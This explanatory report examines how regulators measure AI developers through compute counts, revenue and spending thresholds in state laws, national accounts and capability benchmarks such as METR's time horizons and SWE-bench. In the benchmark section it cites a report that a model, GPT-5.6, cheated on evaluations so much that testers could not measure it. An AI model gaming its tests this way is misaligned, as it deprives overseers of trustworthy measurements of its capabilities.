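Companies' systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. These figures probably understate the shift, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

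Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They found about half of Meta's computing power, none of Apple's, and little information on Google's own chips. They did better with the 25 largest training runs, finding about half of the systems used. Their growth rates are the most reliable results because they concern the largest systems, which are hard to keep secret.

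Country shares need more care, because adding a single large system to the dataset can change them noticeably. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses a later version of the data, gives 77.6 per cent for the United States and 10.8 per cent for China. China's share appeared to reach about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether it really did or whether they had missed American systems.

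The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. In 16-bit operations per second, the American systems had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, they had 850,000 against 110,000, or 7.7 times as much. The second comparison divides each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip without an 8-bit mode therefore counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison, and this probably affects older or Chinese hardware more.

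### Counting cloud regions

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute count public cloud regions instead of estimating numbers of chips. A region is a group of data centres in one area where a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computers. The researchers check which regions offer AI chips. Providers advertise this to customers, so the information is reliable and easy to update. The group's results, published by the *New York Times* in June 2025, showed regions with AI chips in only 32 countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a similar method later that year in a paper written with the same researchers.

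The count of cloud regions shows whether a company can rent AI chips inside its own country, and which country the provider comes from. But a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. The count also excludes chips that nobody offers to the public, including those in government machines and those Meta owns for its own use. A country could therefore rank high while having little computing power, and an official could raise its rank cheaply by persuading a provider to open a small region.

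### What governments collect

European Union rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year on energy, water, waste heat and some measures of server and storage capacity. That threshold covers almost any serious AI site, since 500 kW would power only about 230 of the chips in Colossus 2. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, and the public sees only national and EU totals. Data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt. An official could use the reports to find the largest sites, but would then face the conversion problem already described.

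Even electricity data has been hard to collect in the United States. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have measured computing power directly by requiring the owners of the largest clusters to report it.

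Malaysia may soon require more useful disclosures. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported in an article on the new American rule for remotely accessed chips. Regulators could check each figure against the other. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips like those in Colossus 2. They need about 215 MW of IT power, or 300 MW including cooling, and in normal use the site would draw 180 to 240 MW. If the meter shows 60 MW, most of the chips are switched off, not yet installed or somewhere else.

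The test detects large discrepancies well but small ones poorly. If the operator had resold a fifth of the chips, the site would normally draw between 144 and 192 MW, which overlaps the range for an honest operator. The disclosure's effectiveness will also depend on whether Malaysia asks for each chip's model, since a count alone omits most of what determines computing power.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

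Companies that want investors, customers or cheap electricity tend to announce large plans, which can far exceed their operating capacity. In November 2026, the largest operating site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. The largest by planned capacity was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW projected for 2028. Epoch AI includes a plan only if construction has started and completion seems likely, but many published totals include plans without such a test.

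Ohio provides evidence that developers ask for more power than they need. Asking a utility for a connection used to cost little, and developers could request power for the same project in several places. In 2025 state regulators made large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The fall may overstate the exaggeration, because some of the abandoned projects may have been genuine but too expensive under the new terms. Still, developers requested less once they had to pay for what they reserved, just as Chinese provinces in Xiong's model report less output when they owe taxes on what they report.

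Governments also exaggerate their compute for status, or build capacity because it will be counted. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese plan to reach 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations per second) of national capacity in 32-bit arithmetic by 2025. That would take about 4.5 million H100s at their ordinary 32-bit speed, but only about 300,000 if local authorities reported 16-bit speeds instead. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Local governments had backed many of the projects. If so, even an accurate count of installed chips would overstate the compute that Chinese developers could use.

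Owners have the opposite incentive when disclosure could bring sanctions. The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, shows both incentives in one country. It ranks computers by their speed on a standard 64-bit test, and owners and manufacturers choose whether to submit results.

| TOP500 list | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 37 | 233 |
| November 2015 | 109 | 199 |
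| November 2019 | 228 | 117 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 127 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The number of Chinese machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers tripled in six months of 2015 because Chinese manufacturers had begun to test and submit large numbers of similar machines. Many were ordinary clusters at internet companies. Their benchmark results were real, but the count rose much faster than China's scientific computing did. American manufacturers also submitted machines of this kind.

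The later fall is just as misleading. The United States restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputer makers and research centres in 2019 and 2021, and after that China largely stopped submitting new machines. Foreign experts believe that China had two computers capable of more than 10^18 operations per second by 2021, but neither appeared on the list. Pilz and colleagues included one of them, Sunway OceanLight, although few details were available. In June 2026 China submitted LineShine, built from Huawei processors, which took first place with 2,198 petaflops (2.2 × 10^18 operations per second). By November all of China's listed systems together had 2,357 petaflops, so LineShine accounted for over 90 per cent of the national total. Submitting that one machine had moved China from a minor presence on the list to the second-highest total of any country. The prestige of first place may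 have outweighed the risk, particularly for a machine that depends less on American parts, but this is a guess.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls give buyers a strong reason to hide chips, and the sales method misses chips that are traded illegally. Epoch AI's figure for China excludes smuggled chips.

The best-known attempt to count smuggled AI chips is a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked mainly from press reports and other public signs of smuggling and had to judge how much had gone unreported, so their range is wide. If most of the chips were similar to H100s, 140,000 of them would have added almost as much computing power as Huawei's entire production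 that year, which You and colleagues put at 180,000 H100-equivalents.

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used a narrower method, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. It found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the controls tightened that spring. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips. Court cases give a firmer but much lower figure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutions show that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

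Chinese companies also rent chips that never enter China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to bound the amount, using the capacity that Chinese companies are known to rent as the lower bound and everything that cloud companies could offer for rent as the upper bound. The upper bound is far too high as an estimate of Chinese use, but better data would require cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such a "Know Your Customer" scheme to find out how China uses computing power.

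A country's total compute depends on whether rented chips are counted by owner, location or user. If an American cloud company owns 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a firm in Beijing, the chips count toward the United States by owner, Malaysia by location and China by user. Someone who adds figures from sources that use different methods can easily count the same chips twice. Someone comparing American and Chinese computing power can also move the chips from one side to the other by switching methods, without changing any of the data.

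## Revenue, spending and national accounts as measures of economic capacity

Computing power limits what a developer can train, but complying with safety rules also takes money. A company has to pay engineers to test its models, lawyers to interpret the rules and sometimes outside auditors. American state laws on advanced AI therefore combine a compute threshold with a company's annual revenue. Accountants have long-standing rules for calculating revenue, so it is better defined than training compute, but it is less closely related to the danger the laws address.

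### Why legislators add an economic test

California's SB 53 requires every developer above the compute threshold to report on its new models, but only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A large developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year so that the heavier duties fall on "well-resourced" developers.

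The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 came out of negotiation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among the changes legislators made to meet opposition, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold would be hard to defend as the point at which a company becomes able to comply.

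A newsletter post, *More on SB 53*, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a small company trained it. That is correct, and the legislature partly concedes it, warning in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law. The exemption for smaller companies is easier to defend on grounds of cost. A company with 40 employees can publish a short report and notify the state of an accident, but a full compliance department might use up money it needs for research.

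### Whose revenue counts, and over what period

Under the Californian text in AGORA, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, uses the same definition. New York adopted the same revenue test when it amended its RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

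The affiliate rule stops a large group from putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. Illinois goes further by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which could cover companies that cooperate without a common owner. But neither text defines control. If a technology company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and provides most of its funding, whether the company's revenue counts may depend on its voting rights and its contracts with the laboratory.

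The definition also doesn't specify how to treat sales inside a group. Suppose a parent company has revenue of $300 million and its AI subsidiary has $250 million, of which $100 million came from the parent. Adding the two gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which remove internal sales, would show $450 million. A developer in that position could, without hiding anything, choose the reading that keeps it below the threshold.

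Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The law reaches far fewer of them, because very few will train a model above the compute threshold. The revenue test gives companies that might train one a slight incentive to license a model instead.

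Using the preceding calendar year lets developers know their status each January, but it delays reclassification when their revenue grows. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. It could release several models in 2027 under the lighter duties, even though it could easily afford the heavier ones by then.

A fixed threshold will also become easier to reach as the industry grows. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that opponents of the Illinois bill raised this point. The leading developers already earn far more than $500 million, so the exact amount matters mainly to new companies and to businesses that start developing AI late.

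### Thresholds on spending

Spending shows more directly than revenue what a developer is trying to build. New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It also contained a $5 million test. Cooley describes this as a minimum for a single frontier model, while JD Supra, a legal publisher, connects it with models made by distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that replacing the spending test with a revenue test narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on training and sold nothing would have qualified as large under the old test, but doesn't under the new one.

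SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before reaching the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so the cost threshold would have kept the bill from gradually extending to ordinary models.

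The estimated cost of a training run depends on the price assigned to an hour of chip time. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of its own chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. At an internal price of $2 an hour, the run costs $48 million, and at $4.50 it costs $108 million. SB 1047 would have limited the choice of price by requiring developers to use average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

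Developers can also choose which work to include in a reported cost. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost less than $6 million, a figure it calculated by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that V3 learned partly from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training cost the figure leaves out. DeepSeek wasn't gaming the law, since it was describing its method to other researchers and had no cost threshold to avoid, but the example shows how little of a project a truthful cost figure can include.

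Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on computing, data and testing for a model, except staff and hardware purchases. They would leave out free public resources unless the same developer had released them shortly before. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it as if it had cost nothing. They would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that testing for dangers doesn't push a developer over the threshold. Since much safety work also makes a model more useful, developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

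One proposal is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one sufficient to trigger regulatory duties. A developer that pays people to write training data has high costs and uses little compute, while one that generates the data by machine has low costs and uses a lot of compute. A rule that applies only to developers that exceed both thresholds, as SB 1047's did, lets a developer avoid the duties by reducing whichever measure is easier to reduce.

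Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would assess the whole company instead of a single model. Their illustrative test covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be meant to produce models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Because planned spending counts, the rule could cover a new laboratory before it had finished a model or had any customers.

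Supporters of a spending test argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to update the test less often than a compute threshold. The test would also avoid disputes over how to count synthetic data or failed training runs. The Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because compute is clear, verifiable and correlated with risk. Much of the disagreement is about what the law should regulate. Total spending is a poor guide to the danger of a single model, but it suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting research secrets or screening employees.

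A company could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research budget among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. Their argument is convincing for a company as well known as OpenAI, but a large retailer could more easily stay below the threshold by classifying some of its AI research as ordinary software development.

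Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a spending test would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. They think that if such models became common, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller companies.

### What revenue misses

The tests give different results for developers that are well funded in different ways. The four below are invented, and each has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP:

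| Developer | Group revenue | AI research spending | Spending on training compute | Revenue above $500 million? | Research above $1 billion? | Compute spending above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory with no product | $5 million | $1.5 billion | $600 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI unit of a retail group | $80 billion | $300 million | $120 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| State-funded institute | $20 million | $400 million | $150 million | No | No | Yes |
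| Small start-up | $60 million | $200 million | $80 million | No | No | No |

The most serious flaw in a revenue test is that it misses new laboratories. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Investors' money isn't revenue, so such a laboratory could train a very capable model and still count as "small" in California until it began to sell something.

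A revenue test covers the AI unit of a retail group because the whole group's sales count. But the group's $80 billion in sales shows only that the group could pay for compliance, not how large the AI unit is.

A state-backed developer may rely on grants. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, funds the institute that developed Falcon 180B. The Illinois law's definition of a person lists private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a laboratory that is legally part of a government may fall outside the law. If a government owns the laboratory through a company, it is unclear whether the revenue of the government's other companies would count.

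### Booked revenue and run-rate revenue

The state laws use revenue for a completed year. Most published figures for AI companies are run rates instead, which scale up a recent month or quarter:

Run-rate revenue = latest month's revenue × 12

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for goods and services it has supplied. It is close to the run rate when sales are steady and well below it when sales grow fast. If a company's monthly revenue grows by the same percentage each month and triples over a year, its run rate in December is about 57 per cent higher than the revenue it booked that year. A developer announcing a run rate of $700 million in December could therefore have booked only about $445 million and remain below the $500 million threshold throughout the next year.

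OpenAI's figures for 2025 show a gap of about this size. Its finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion, while press reports put revenue for the year at around $13 billion.

The figures for 2026 are larger and less certain. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). If that figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, Anthropic's revenue in July was about $5.4 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). A report in mid-August had put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion. Revenue could have grown that fast in about seven weeks, but the reports may also have used different definitions. Annual recurring revenue normally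 covers only subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue, whereas a run rate may scale up any recent sale. No auditor had checked any of these figures.

Companies can also record the same sale differently. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model and keeps $20. The developer may book $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or just $80 of revenue, depending on whether accounting rules treat the developer or the cloud company as the seller. An analyst comparing two developers could mistake this accounting difference for a difference in sales.

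Private companies in the United States don't usually have to publish audited accounts. One trigger for disclosure is the number of registered shareholders. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, argues that this trigger made sense when the number of shareholders reflected a company's influence, but that a company worth $500 billion might now have only 200 institutional holders. Moini would add triggers such as valuation or revenue, which would give regulators audited figures for companies whose run rates they now learn from the press.

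### Sales between suppliers and investors

AI companies often buy from their own investors. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which rented Microsoft's computers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to build data centres with Nvidia's chips.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory. The laboratory spends all of it renting computing from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion of that on the chip maker's products. The cloud company books $10 billion of revenue and the chip maker books $7 billion, so the industry appears to have earned $17 billion although nobody outside it has bought anything. Each sale may be genuine, with chips delivered and used, but it is a mistake to add the sales together or to treat them as evidence that consumers and businesses want $17 billion worth of AI.

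Money that an investor spends on a laboratory's products counts toward a revenue threshold, but the same amount invested in the laboratory doesn't. A laboratory that wants to impress other investors therefore has a reason to encourage purchases, while one trying to stay below $500 million in revenue could ask for the money as investment.

### What French companies did at 50 employees

When employers in France reached 50 employees, they had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and give the labour ministry detailed information about their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured the effect of these rules using data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. American data showed no such drop.

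In their model, a manager of ability α with n workers produces αf(n) and pays each worker a wage w. Profit depends on whether the firm has crossed the threshold:

Profit = αf(n) − wn, with 49 workers or fewer

Profit = αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

F is the fixed cost of the rules, and τ is above 1 if they also make each worker more expensive. A manager who would otherwise employ slightly more than 49 workers earns more by stopping at 49. In one numerical example, the rules add 1 per cent to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed cost of 7 per cent of one worker's wage. No firm then chooses to have 50 to 59 workers, and a firm that would have had 61 without the rules may stay at 49. These small costs have a large effect because a firm loses little profit by being somewhat smaller than its most profitable size.

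Researchers estimate bunching by comparing the actual number of firms at each size with the number they would expect without the threshold. To get the expected number, they fit a smooth curve to firms well away from the threshold and extend it across the sizes near the threshold. If the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 workers and the data contain 1,400, the excess is 400. There should be a corresponding shortage just above the threshold.

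Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so on logarithmic scales the number of firms falls in a straight line as size rises. Garicano and colleagues found that the French line continued at a lower level above 50 employees. From that drop they calculated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. Because that large difference comes from assumptions about French wages, the evidence that firms bunch is much stronger than either estimate of the national cost.

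An excess of firms at 49 workers could also mean that some firms had 52 and reported 49. Productivity can't distinguish these cases, because output per worker will look unusually high whether a capable manager stops hiring at 49 or leaves three workers out of the report. Garicano and colleagues found that their results held when they allowed for ways of evading the rules. A more direct test is to compare the number of workers a firm declares with payroll records, which list each employee for social insurance. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues did this in 2022 and found much less bunching in the payroll records, which suggests that a good part of the excess came from under-reporting. To the extent that it did, fewer firms actually stayed small and the economic damage was lower.

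AI developers may respond less to a revenue threshold than French employers did to a threshold of 50 workers. Suppose the heavier duties that start at $500 million in revenue cost a developer $5 million a year, and each additional dollar of sales brings 25 cents of profit. Staying below the threshold would then be profitable only if the developer's revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $520 million. A developer whose annual revenue triples every year would pass through that range in about two weeks. The incentive to stay below the threshold is stronger for a slow-growing company. It is also stronger in Illinois, where a large developer must also pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

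No study has tested whether developers hold their revenue below $500 million. Too few companies have trained models above 10^26 FLOP for anyone to fit a reliable curve to their revenues, so evidence would have to come from individual companies' accounts. A developer could, for instance, move real revenue into the following year by delaying delivery of a large order from December to January.

### AI in the national accounts

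Governments also want to know how much economic capacity a whole country has devoted to AI. The obvious source is the national accounts, which can mislead about AI even where nobody has falsified them. GDP measures production within a country, and statisticians can calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Spending on a new data centre, including its building and servers, counts as investment. If an American company spends $3 billion on local construction and $7 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. Imports are subtracted because the investment total includes goods produced abroad, not because imports harm the economy.

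The calculation is harder in practice because an American company may design a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes. The designer's earnings belong in American GDP, but statisticians have to trace them through sales between companies in several countries.

National accounts treat software that a company uses for more than a year as investment, even if its own staff wrote it. Training a model can therefore add to GDP, while using it to answer free users' questions does not. Suppose a developer pays an American cloud company $1 billion to train a model it will use for several years. Statisticians can record the cost as investment in software, which raises GDP by $1 billion. If the developer instead spends the $1 billion on answering free users' questions, the cloud company's output still rises by $1 billion, but the developer uses up the same amount without selling anything, so GDP does not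 change.

Free services can reduce GDP. If a student stops paying a tutor $600 a year and learns just as much from a free chatbot, measured output still falls by $600 unless the student spends the money on something else.

GDP also does not subtract depreciation. If a country's $30 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, it has to spend $6 billion a year to maintain its computing power, and all of that spending counts as investment. A country replacing obsolete chips can therefore report as much AI investment as one adding new capacity.

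In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted new international accounting rules, the 2025 System of National Accounts. The rules treat data as an asset that companies produce, normally valued at what it cost to make. If a company spends $10 million collecting and organising data for its own long-term use, statisticians will count the $10 million as investment, though they may previously have treated much of it as a running cost. Under the rules, countries should also report AI separately within software, and measures that subtract depreciation get more prominence. Free services remain outside GDP. Most countries will need until about 2030 to apply the changes, which will raise reported GDP somewhat even if companies do no additional work.

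Estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 per cent of GDP, accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39 per cent of growth over the first nine months to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the year at "basically zero".

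Most of this disagreement comes from differences in method. Furman's categories include ordinary computers and office software, and neither his figure nor the St. Louis one fully subtracts imported equipment. Hatzius gave more weight to imports. AI's share of growth also depends on how the rest of the economy performs. If AI investment adds 1 percentage point, it accounts for 91 per cent of growth in a year when the economy grows by 1.1 per cent and a third when it grows by 3 per cent. None of the three estimates measures how much more productive AI has made its users, or how much other investment there would have been if the money and electricity had not gone to data centres.

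### The Census Bureau's question about AI

Rewording a survey question can change the measured share of companies that use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and used to ask whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and the reported rate rose from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

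A bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could correctly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing its behaviour. Neither the bakery nor the Bureau had anything to gain from a higher figure. The broader question is arguably better, since companies use AI for accounts, marketing and recruitment as well as for making what they sell.

Some of the increase may be real. Under the old wording, the rate rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a month. At that pace, another 8 points would have taken about two and a half years, so the new wording probably explains nearly all of the jump. The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording change by asking a random half of the businesses the old question and the other half the new one. Without such a comparison,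 the safest way to measure the spread of AI is to calculate growth separately before and after November 2025.

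## Measuring capability directly

Compute and revenue measure a developer's resources. A regulator can instead give the finished model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The result is closer to what the law is meant to address, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if it was cheap to train. But someone has to choose the tasks, how to run the model and what counts as success, and those choices can change a score by much more than the usual errors in measuring training compute.

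### Capability in the AI Act

The European Commission applies Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, warns that a model's full abilities may become clearer only after release.

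When the Commission itself designates a model, it uses the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. These include benchmarks, but the first ones listed are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute, for which the Commission may substitute estimated cost, time or energy. A decision about capability can therefore still rest partly on the model's inputs.

The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six non-binding external studies to inform such decisions. One is the compute study by Erben and colleagues, two cover modified models and how many people a model reaches, and three propose ways to test models directly.

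*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding whether a model is general-purpose by testing it in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each question would be rated by how demanding it is, so that the results show what level of difficulty the model can handle. The regulator would then combine the four results, and the type of average it uses can change the classification. A model that scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 0.7, but its harmonic mean, which penalises a single low score, is 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model is general-purpose by the first calculation but not by the second. The paper leaves the choice of average and pass mark to the regulator.

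### Combining benchmarks into an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Researchers combine several because each covers a narrow range of skills and is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they all get nearly full marks.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, collected results for 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options, GPQA Diamond has questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH level 5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. With each score written as a number from 0 to 1, it gave:

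Index = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here G is the score on GPQA Diamond, P the score on MMLU-Pro, M the score on MATH level 5 and H the score on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues used the index of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99, as an illustrative threshold, and nine of the 33 models reached it. Only two would have reached a threshold set at o1-preview's index of 2.79. The threshold is a policy decision, and it affects the result more than any other number in the method. The weights matter much less. After adjusting for how widely the scores on each benchmark vary, the four benchmarks count almost equally, and removing any one of them leaves about 96 per cent of pairs of models in the same order.

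An index can't correct a badly run test. DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest openly available models, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73 per cent in mathematics, against 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result is almost certainly another fault or a missing value that the researchers filled in statistically. They present the data as a proof of concept and say a real assessment would need to be much more rigorous.

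The proposal would save money by giving the full set of tests only to models that pass the cheaper ones. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would not be tested further. This makes the outcome depend heavily on one result. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and had an index of 1.34, well above the threshold. A set-up error that lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 3.5 points would have reduced the index by only 0.09, but it would have ended the assessment at the first step.

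The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses dozens of benchmarks and doesn't require every model to take all of them. It borrows a method from school examinations, in which each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the values together to best fit the published scores. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 make it possible to compare benchmarks 1 and 3.

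This lets a regulator add harder benchmarks without starting again. But the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so an index of 150 doesn't correspond to any particular ability. New results can also change the estimates for old models, so a model could cross a legal threshold without changing.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

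METR, a nonprofit research group, measures capability in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person would need for a task. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The agent itself may take much less time or much more. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

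METR records which tasks the agent completes and fits a curve of roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The time a human needs for the task is *t*, the time horizon is *h*, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, an agent would complete about 75 per cent of half-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks. For it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, tasks could be no longer than 21 minutes. A law based on time horizons would therefore have to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

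The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The estimates become less precise as models improve, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them and skilled people must spend days establishing how long each new task takes. The horizon also describes software work, and the same model may do much better or worse in biology or law.

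### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The Joint Research Centre (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of the weaknesses of benchmarks. Two audits by OpenAI show that benchmark errors can be large.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that programmers have already fixed in open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely used this subset to compare models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues included 50 of its problems in their proposed set of tests.

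OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the faulty problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for.

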